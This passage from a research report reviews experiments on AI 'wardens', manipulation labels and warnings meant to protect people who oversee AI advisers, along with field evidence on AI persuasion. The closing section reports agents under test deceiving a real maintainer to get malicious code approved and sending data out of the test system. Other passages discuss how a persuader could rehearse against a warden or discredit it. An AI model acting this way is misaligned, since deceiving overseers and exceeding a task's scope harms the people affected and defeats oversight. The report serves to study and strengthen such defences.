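Wachowiak and colleagues gave 120 online participants four decisions each, including a hiring decision like the one between Lind and Okafor. The AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired, in two randomly chosen decisions and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and others had none. The adviser was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no special training.

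The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. That is a large improvement, but 30.4 percent is still high, since a persuader with three independent attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three (1 − 0.696³).

| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success rate (points) | What the warden did when the adviser was honest |
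|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 | Mistook discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 | Made people less willing to grant justified access |
| Board pitch | A risky business strategy | 38 | Nudged people towards the better choice |
| Investment | A fund with high broker fees | 45 | Encouraged people to avoid the worst case at the expense of average returns |

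Each scenario had only about 60 decisions with an adversary, and the fall in the hiring scenario could be due to chance.

The warden did best where it could judge the request itself. In the file access scenario, it pointed out that a website project doesn't require access to all of the user's personal files. In the investment scenario, it told one participant to trust their own calculation of the expected returns. Comparing two candidates' records can't be reduced to a calculation, so in the hiring scenario the warden had to rely more on signs of pressure, which are ambiguous. In one false alarm, it flagged an honest consultant for raising new doubts about a candidate right after the participant had said they preferred him, although an honest consultant who saw a weakness in that candidate would also have raised it then.

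People with a warden resisted the adversary better than people without one, which is evidence of augmentation. The results can't show synergy, because the warden never made the decisions by itself. In the investment scenario, where the warden apparently had the right answer, it might have chosen better alone than the team did.

### How strong the warden has to be

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models played every role, including the person being persuaded. Some of the 14 scenarios were close to real oversight decisions. In one, an AI confined to a sandbox asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. In another, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model despite three unresolved test findings.

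The main simulations used seven families of models. In each family, the strongest model was the adversary and the weakest was its target. The warden came from the same family and was as weak as the target, as strong as the adversary, or in between.

| Warden | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the target) | 13.5% |
| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the adversary) | 10.8% |

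The weak warden provided 21.2 points of protection, compared with 23.9 for the strong one. This is the most encouraging result so far for overseers whose tools lag behind the persuader. In the games run by Engels and colleagues, by contrast, a monitor rated 400 points below an escaping AI stopped it only about one time in ten. One likely reason is that these wardens had an easier task. They only had to notice that an adviser was pushing, and the adviser wasn't trying to hide this from them.

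The adversary's standard instructions also limited it to two to four sentences at a time, a restriction that a real adversary might not have. The limit removes most of the speed and volume that make AI persuaders effective against human experts. A warden might struggle with an adviser that makes 37 factual claims in 14 minutes.

When facing an adversary, the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore recommend using the simulations to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people are manipulated.

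### What false alarms cost

When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how often advisers are dishonest. Let p be the share of conversations with an adversary, and suppose that a manipulated decision does k times as much harm as a good decision lost to a false alarm. The warden prevents 35.0 manipulated decisions per 100 adversarial conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations, so it pays if:

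35.0 × k × p > 8.6 × (1 − p)

The break-even share is 8.6/(8.6 + 35.0k).

| Harm of a manipulated decision, relative to a lost good one (k) | Share of conversations that must be adversarial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.025% |

If a manipulated approval and a needless refusal do equal damage, a manager whose advisers are honest nine times out of ten would do better without the warden. But for an engineer who guards a server, a manipulated approval might do 100 times as much damage as a needless refusal. The warden would then be worth using even if only 1 conversation in 400 were adversarial.

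The warden might still be unpopular with the people it protects, because most of them would only ever see it spoil good decisions. If 1 percent of conversations are adversarial, then in 10,000 conversations the warden prevents 35 manipulated decisions and spoils about 850 good ones, or about 24 for each one it prevents. That is still worthwhile when k is 100.

The 8.6-point loss is estimated from about 240 decisions with honest advisers, so the true loss could plausibly be close to zero or twice as large. If it were twice as large, the break-even share with equal stakes would be 33 percent. The estimate also counts some decisions that were hardly losses. In the file access scenario, people who refused the honest agent's request usually offered a narrower alternative that many security engineers would have recommended, such as uploading only the files it needed or pasting in the text.

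The losses in the hiring and investment scenarios were more real. In hiring, the warden reduced the adversary's success by only 19 points and its false alarms did more damage than average, so the break-even share must be above 31 percent. In the simulations, where the warden reduced honest advisers' success by 14.8 points, the break-even share was about 40 percent.

A single warning is also weak evidence that an adviser is dishonest. In the simulations, the warden sent a little over twice as many high-risk notes about adversaries as about honest agents. A user who initially saw a 1 percent chance that the adviser was dishonest should therefore raise that estimate to only about 2 percent after a high-risk note. A sensible user would respond by checking the particular thing the note mentions.

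### Labels on manipulative tactics

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a tool that gives much more detail than a warden does. They asked 488 people in the US to seek advice from a chatbot on a topic such as productivity or whether to trust companies with personal data. The chatbot always had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

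About half the participants used DISARM. After the third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the tool. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure it used (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden incentive it might serve.

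People without the tool moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their final beliefs.

The 78 percent figure depends on nearly perfect detection. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and DISARM displayed that plan, which a real manipulator wouldn't provide. When Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text, it agreed with human annotators hardly more often than chance. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so the task may be hard for anyone. A warden's job is easier in this respect, because it can warn that something is wrong without naming the tactic correctly.

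The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it did not measure how often such a tool would turn people against good advice. DISARM may also have lowered trust in AI assistants in general. Among people who had it, the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale by the end of the study, while it barely changed among the others.

People with the tool seldom confronted the chatbot about its motives. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages these participants sent. About 41 percent contained no resistance, 28 percent argued with the content of the advice, and 24 percent tried to redirect the chatbot, for example by asking for specifics or for the other side. Fewer than 5 percent accused it of manipulation or told it to stop. People who resisted less tended to shift more, but this may be because those who were harder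 to persuade argued more.

At the end, the researchers told everyone what the chatbot had been trying to do. Among people without the tool, willingness to act on the chatbot's advice then fell from 4.2 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. People with the tool were already at 3.2 before they were told. Learning about the manipulation afterwards lowered willingness less than seeing it labelled at the time, which suggests that a later audit may not fully undo a persuader's influence.

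A tool's design also affects whether people use it. An early version of DISARM had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic used so far. People said in interviews that they found it overwhelming and mostly ignored it. The researchers kept the small tags but replaced the panel with a summary that people could open when they wanted.

### A warning before the conversation

A general warning can be given without first detecting persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants in a few sentences that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then talked to an AI that tried to change their minds about politics. The first experiment had 1,992 American participants and covered housing policy, and the second had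 1,216 and covered 15 topics, from the minimum wage to gun sales.

Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The general warning alone reduced attitude change by 45.9 percent.

"Roughly half" may overstate the effect. The warnings reduced attitude change by about 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The averages weight the topics and experiments differently, so neither figure is simply wrong, but the size of the effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

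A British experiment found a similar effect with a more specific message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Without disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards its position. A prominent label saying it was an AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. The shift fell to 6.3 points in a third group, who could read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim.

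Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Judging by this evidence, telling them does little to protect them from persuasion. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose works better, but only if whoever deployed the chatbot is honest. An overseer can't rely on this disclosure if the AI acquired a goal in training that its developer doesn't know about.

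Warnings don't always protect people from AI persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. When an AI shopping assistant promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 percent of people chose one. When the researchers also warned people about the promotion and labelled the books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance.

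One possible explanation is that these people had little to lose. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no worse than the others, and people had no strong reason to refuse one they liked. People who learn that a chatbot is meant to change their politics may feel they have more at stake. If so, warnings should work better for an engineer who understands what an attacker could do with server access than for someone choosing a book.

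### How much an AI tool adds to plain suspicion

A warden's presence suggests to people that the adviser might be dishonest, and its notes identify what in particular looks wrong. A written warning provides only the general suspicion. If that suspicion accounts for most of the benefit, an overseer could get it from a few sentences of text. These would cost almost nothing, and no persuader could evade them by hiding its deception, because a fixed warning doesn't have to detect anything.

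Poonsiriwong and colleagues directly compared advance briefings with live alerts. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. In 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot used tactics such as flattery or slanted descriptions. The live alerts came from an animated dog that barked and displayed a question for the user to think about.

| Protection | Manipulative suggestions followed |
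|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts did clearly better than no protection. They also beat the briefings by about six points, but with 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that size would take about 160 people per group. Making people write a reply to each alert didn't help and may have hurt.

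The table below sets the experiments side by side. The last column is the percentage reduction in whatever each experiment measured.

| Experiment | Protection | What the researchers measured | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Live warden | Decisions that went the adversary's way | 65.4% | 30.4% | 54% |
| Smith and colleagues | Live labels from the chatbot's own plan | Change in belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |
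| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Live alerts | Manipulative suggestions followed | 71.7% | 53.7% | 25% |
| Orchinik and Rand | General or specific warning beforehand | Change in political attitude | Varied by topic | Varied by topic | 48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatbot's instructions shown | Change in political attitude | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning and labels | Sponsored book chosen | 61.2% | 55.5% | 9% |

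The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they don't rank the tools reliably. Some people would have made the adversary's preferred choice without any persuasion. If that were true of 15 percent of the participants in the warden experiment, the adversary would have added 50.4 percentage points without the warden and 15.4 with it, and the reduction in its influence would be 69 percent instead of 54. Changes in belief or attitude don't have this problem, but a person who moves ten points on a scale may not act any differently.

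The persuaders and the stakes also differed. Still, the table shows that written warnings sometimes reduce persuasion about as much as live AI tools do, so halving persuasion isn't enough to show that a tool's AI caused the reduction.

Suspicion that made people reject good and bad advice equally would reduce the success of honest and dishonest advisers by the same number of points. With equal stakes, it would do more good than harm only if more than 50 percent of conversations were adversarial. In the false-alarm calculation, the warden's threshold was about 20 percent, so people with a warden were not just more suspicious of everything. But a warning might also make people read more carefully and reject mostly bad advice. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which is hopeful, but they did not test it with an honest adviser.

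In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, telling the target to be sceptical worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better. The adversary's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden's notes gave reasons for concern than when the warden could only send a fixed alert. But simulated targets follow written instructions unusually closely, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people respond to the advice, the alerts or just the warden's presence.

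An experiment with a sham warden could test whether wardens help only by making people more suspicious. Some participants would get a general warning, some a working warden, and some a sham one that sends equally alarming notes at random moments. Each group would face both honest and dishonest advisers. If people with the sham warden did as well as those with the real one, the benefit would come from suspicion. If the real warden did better mainly by preserving trust in honest advisers, that would also matter, because a tool that is no better at stopping manipulation could still be much less burdensome to use.

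### Fact-checking with AI

A fact-checker compares the adviser's claims with outside evidence, so it can help even when nothing about the conversation looks manipulative. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested the most favourable case, an AI whose verdicts were always right. People's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 percent, which means they still disagreed with the AI a fifth of the time.

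People were right 63.3 percent of the time without a checker. If they followed wrong verdicts as readily as right ones, a checker would improve their accuracy only if it was right more often than that. Most current models would be on ordinary claims, but a persuader can choose claims that the checker is likely to get wrong.

*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) cites a study in which users tended to adopt an AI's credibility ratings of posts even when their own judgment had been right and the AI's was wrong. The paper proposes a tool that prompts people to question a text without giving a verdict. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues lends some support to this approach, because showing people the evidence alone was the only kind of help that didn't backfire when the AI was wrong.

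Regular use may also make people less accurate when they no longer have help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people who discussed news items with an AI were 21 percentage points more accurate while they had its help. But by the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items, measured right after they used the AI, had fallen by 15.3 points. Their accuracy before each conversation hadn't changed significantly, so they may have become less careful after being helped rather than lost a skill. An overseer affected in this way would still be at a disadvantage if the tool suddenly stopped working.

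### Harder conditions than these experiments set

None of the persuaders in these experiments could practise against the protective tool. A real persuader might test its messages on a copy of the warden until one passed. It could also attack the warden's credibility, as the liars in deception chess did with the honest adviser. For example, a hiring consultant might mention early on that the company's monitoring tool tends to flag any discussion of trade-offs, which was true of the warden in the experiment.

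However, concealment made persuasion less effective when Salvi and colleagues told some of their shopping assistants to hide that they were promoting certain books. Fewer people noticed the promotion, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. That is still twice what chance would produce, since a fifth of the books were sponsored. A warden might therefore offer some protection even if it catches nothing, by forcing the persuader to use gentler methods.

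The harder case is a persuader who tells the truth but only one side of it. One choice in the AI Watchdog experiment came close to this. The chatbot described one hotel in two or three warm sentences and the other in a single plain one, although the favoured hotel was more expensive and had worse ratings. Half the people without protection chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13 percent of those who had alerts they could dismiss.

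The difference is striking, but the researchers had given the tool a description of this imbalance, and participants could click through to the hotels' ratings. A warden that sees only the conversation can detect that one candidate gets less attention, but not that the consultant has left out a reference nobody has mentioned. To detect the omission, the warden needs the candidates' files or a second adviser with a reason to argue for Okafor.

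The participants were also mostly ordinary online workers. Experts might gain less from a warden because they would spot more bad requests themselves. If a warden prevented half as many manipulated decisions among experts but spoiled just as many good ones, the break-even share would rise from 20 to 33 percent, assuming equal stakes. But experts might also be better at ignoring false alarms, which would lower the break-even share, so the tools need testing on the people who will use them.

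Single sessions also don't show what happens after months of use. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people with dismissable alerts saw about 13 of them in one session, and about four of those came at turns where the script called for no manipulation. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people respond less to security warnings they see repeatedly. Over months, the adviser would also have time to earn trust with good advice, and both trends would favour a persuader that waits before manipulating people.

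The warden itself might be biased. A company that sells AI advisers could supply a warden that rarely criticises the company's products, or an attacker could tamper with one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call a monitor like theirs a second layer of persuasion, because theirs changed people's choices without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. They recommend independent audits of the monitor as well as the adviser.

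Users probably couldn't detect a warden's bias on their own. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 before they were told which advisers were honest. Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback kept believing an assistant that was always wrong. They also found that a conversation with an AI was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. This should limit the harm a biased warden can do with short notes, but it also puts an honest warden at a disadvantage against an adviser that can hold a conversation. Researchers could test the effect of a biased warden just by swapping the roles, so that the adviser is honest and the warden has the hidden goal.

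## What deployed tools and real incidents show

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most were paid to read what the AI wrote. Researchers and commentators disagree about how much of the persuasive effect remains outside the laboratory, where people are free to ignore the AI.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Tadepalli argues that if AI is a superhuman persuader available to every campaign and intelligence agency, its effects should be visible by now. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost heavily. If the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

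A few campaigns also used AI chatbots to text voters, which is closer to what the laboratory studies tested. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, these chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. But Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept talking for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that means 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations.

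According to Tadepalli, foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon thinks being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Campaigns would welcome that saving, but it wouldn't transform elections. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a similar case and predicts that most people will keep reading little political news however much they use AI. Huxiu's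 *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

The election results alone are weak evidence. Most of the money went on ads, whereas AI's lead over human experts comes from conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

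A field experiment provides much better evidence for the sceptics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

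The stealth result depends on both how often people gave the chatbot a chance to argue for the policy and how far each argument moved them. If the policy seldom came up, the arguments may have been persuasive but rare. Only the combined effect matters for elections, and Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

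Contrary to the sceptics, there is evidence that AI persuasion works in the field when people are paying attention. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. They abandoned the study after a public backlash. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test where contractors rated written arguments of the same kind. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, which may have helped them. Linch considers this realistic because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will probably let it lie too.

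Another doubt is whether people who say they have changed their minds will act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI had a sizable effect on whether people signed real petitions. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so the result doesn't show that an AI could get people's attention by itself.

Even after weighing the Reddit study, Linch guesses that current AI systems, judged across all kinds of persuasion, are better than an ordinary person but worse than an ordinary professional. This is compatible with AI systems beating champion debaters in a chat, because a professional also has to find an audience, build relationships and choose the moment.

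### Overseers have to read what the AI writes

Overseers probably can't take much comfort from the sceptics' case. This is an inference, because the field studies above involve voters, chatbot users and forum members, not people who supervise AI systems at work.

A voter can ignore a text message, but an engineer who approves access requests has to open them, and the hiring manager asked for the consultant's opinion. Both conversations are already about the decision, so an adviser doesn't have to wait for the topic to come up. The overseer's position therefore looks more like Kalla's single open conversation than the eight weeks of stealth. Simon's other obstacle, existing opinions, may also be lower, because the engineer has probably never thought about this particular request, while most voters already have a view on taxes.

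*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. The targets in such cases have to pay attention, because recruiters must read applications, just as engineers must read access requests. AISI adds that such examples don't show how effective AI-assisted influence is.

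Overseers also have advantages that Kalla's participants lacked. They can ask for files, consult a colleague or refuse, and they can check an access request against facts, which often isn't possible with an opinion on economic policy. So the 21 points aren't an estimate of how often an overseer would give in.

Kalla's stealth result is more reassuring about an assistant that pursues an agenda on the side, such as a coding assistant that argues for lighter monitoring whenever the subject comes up. If the effect were as small as in the experiment, about 10 of 1,000 employees would change their answer to a yes-or-no question after eight weeks. That would hardly matter in a staff vote, but it could matter if any one of those employees could approve lighter monitoring alone.

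A company could also give an engineer some of the protection that voters get from not reading persuasive messages, by having the AI request access on a short form that lists only the files and the purpose. The engineer would lose some useful explanation, and the AI could still lie on the form, but it would have far less room to argue.

### Scam warnings on phones

A telephone scammer already has the victim's attention, and the victim often has to decide before the call ends. Some phones now have a tool that warns users during such calls, and it is the closest thing to a warden in everyday use. On Google's Pixel phones, for example, a small AI model can analyse a call as it happens and alert the user if the conversation resembles a scam, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer. A similar tool checks text messages. The model runs on the phone, so the conversation doesn't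 have to be sent to a company's servers.

Most calls are legitimate, so how much a user should trust a scam warning depends mostly on how often the tool raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls are scams and the tool catches 80 of them.

| False alarms among honest calls | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 89% |

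These figures are invented, but they show why readers can learn very little from a detection rate published by itself. The same tool with the same detection rate could be wrong in more than half of its warnings or in about one in nine.

It is harder to find out whether the warnings reduce losses. People who switch them on may already be more careful than others, so comparing users with non-users could overstate the tool's effect. Scammers may also turn to people without the tool, so that its users lose less money but total losses stay the same. And a correct warning helps only if the person believes it before paying. A vendor's count of suspicious calls doesn't address any of these problems. A phone company could get a much better answer by switching the warnings on for randomly chosen customers and comparing their losses with everyone else's, ideally with a regulator or university doing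 the analysis. The spread of these tools shows that companies can fit a simple warden into an ordinary phone, but whether it protects people will remain unclear until independent figures cover detection, false alarms and losses.

Running the model on the phone also limits its size, while an AI that makes scam calls can run on a data centre's hardware, so the capability gap may be wide. The scammer can buy the same phone to rehearse on, and would receive any updates to the model too.

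### Fact-checking notes written by AI

Crowd fact-checking has left a much better public record. On Community Notes, a programme run by the social platform X, volunteers write short corrections with sources for posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and it appears under the post only if enough raters with different political perspectives find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI accounts have been able to write notes under the same rules, but people still decide which notes appear.

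AI was soon writing many of the Community Notes on X. An early analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes that became visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. AI's share of notes rated helpful peaked at nearly 59 percent in May 2026 and was 53.6 percent over a seven-day period later that month, according to the public tracker *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*.

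Raters also seem to think the notes are good. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes an AI writer that researchers built and ran on X. It searched the web and the platform, decided whether a post needed a note, and drafted one. Raters across the political spectrum rated its notes more favourably than human ones. The advantage remained when the researchers looked only at raters who had judged every note on the same post, so the AI did not do better merely by picking easier posts. The R Street Institute, a think tank, examined 423,915 notes by people and 24 active AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. Its summary, *New R Street Study*, also concludes that the AI writers outperform humans.

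Ratings don't measure accuracy, however. If developers tune AI note writers to win high ratings, the notes could become more convincing without becoming more accurate, as can happen with language models trained on human approval. The programme partly guards against this by requiring each note to cite sources and satisfy people who usually disagree. But those people may share a blind spot on a technical question unrelated to politics. To measure accuracy, experts would have to check a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them.

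Speed has been a serious weakness of Community Notes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online extremism and disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. Most views and engagement come in a post's first hours. If a post received half of its remaining views every five hours, a note that arrived after 15 hours would be in time for only an eighth of its views.

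AI can shorten only part of that delay. Suppose writing the note takes 5 of the 15 hours and rating it takes the other 10. An AI that drafts instantly would get the note published after 10 hours, in time for a quarter of the views. To do much better, the programme would need faster raters, fewer raters per note, or an AI that does the rating. The last two would weaken the human check that makes people trust the notes. More AI drafts could even slow publication if they give raters more to read. ISD published its figure in December 2025, before AI wrote most of the helpful notes, so the delay may be different now.

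Many misleading posts never get a visible note. ISD found that accurate, well-sourced notes about politically charged events often went unpublished, which left false claims unanswered. It also suspects that publishing more notes on such topics would reduce trust in the programme. Requiring broad agreement among raters thus keeps false alarms low but lets much misinformation through, whereas an engineer guarding a server would accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

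The share of misleading posts that get a note in time is much harder to measure. The share of notes that raters approve is easy to calculate from X's data, but it leaves out misleading posts that nobody tried to correct. Measuring how many misleading posts get timely notes requires a sample of posts chosen regardless of whether they have notes, and people to judge which ones are misleading. Without this sample and these judgments, a rise in the number of AI notes could mean better coverage or just more notes on the same popular posts.

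Community Notes works as an audit, so it would be too slow for an overseer who has to decide during a conversation. A company could still use the method for decisions that can wait. An AI would write objections to a proposal, and the decision-maker would see only those that several people with different outlooks find sound.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, AI models under test tried to influence real people whose job included deciding whether to trust a piece of code. The institute was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times with seven models. To see the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

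In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the test's scope and directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used deception to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

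Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that it did so to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits, but agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed. This matters for oversight because the pressure on a human reviewer came from a model that was only trying to solve a technical problem, whereas most of the persuaders in the experiments had instructions to persuade. The maintainer faced a real attempt, though AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

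The refusal shows that a person can stop such an attempt, but not how often people would. A single failure wouldn't be surprising even from a persuader that succeeds half the time. AISI doesn't mention the maintainer having an AI tool to help, so the case isn't evidence for or against wardens.

The maintainer was also better placed than many overseers. The code itself could be inspected, regardless of what anyone said about it, and a sceptical outsider could run it safely. A maintainer can leave a proposed change waiting for days, usually with little harm. The manager choosing between Lind and Okafor can't wait that long and has nothing as conclusive as code to test.

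AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI's monitoring caught the behaviour only afterwards because it was not designed to work in real time. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.
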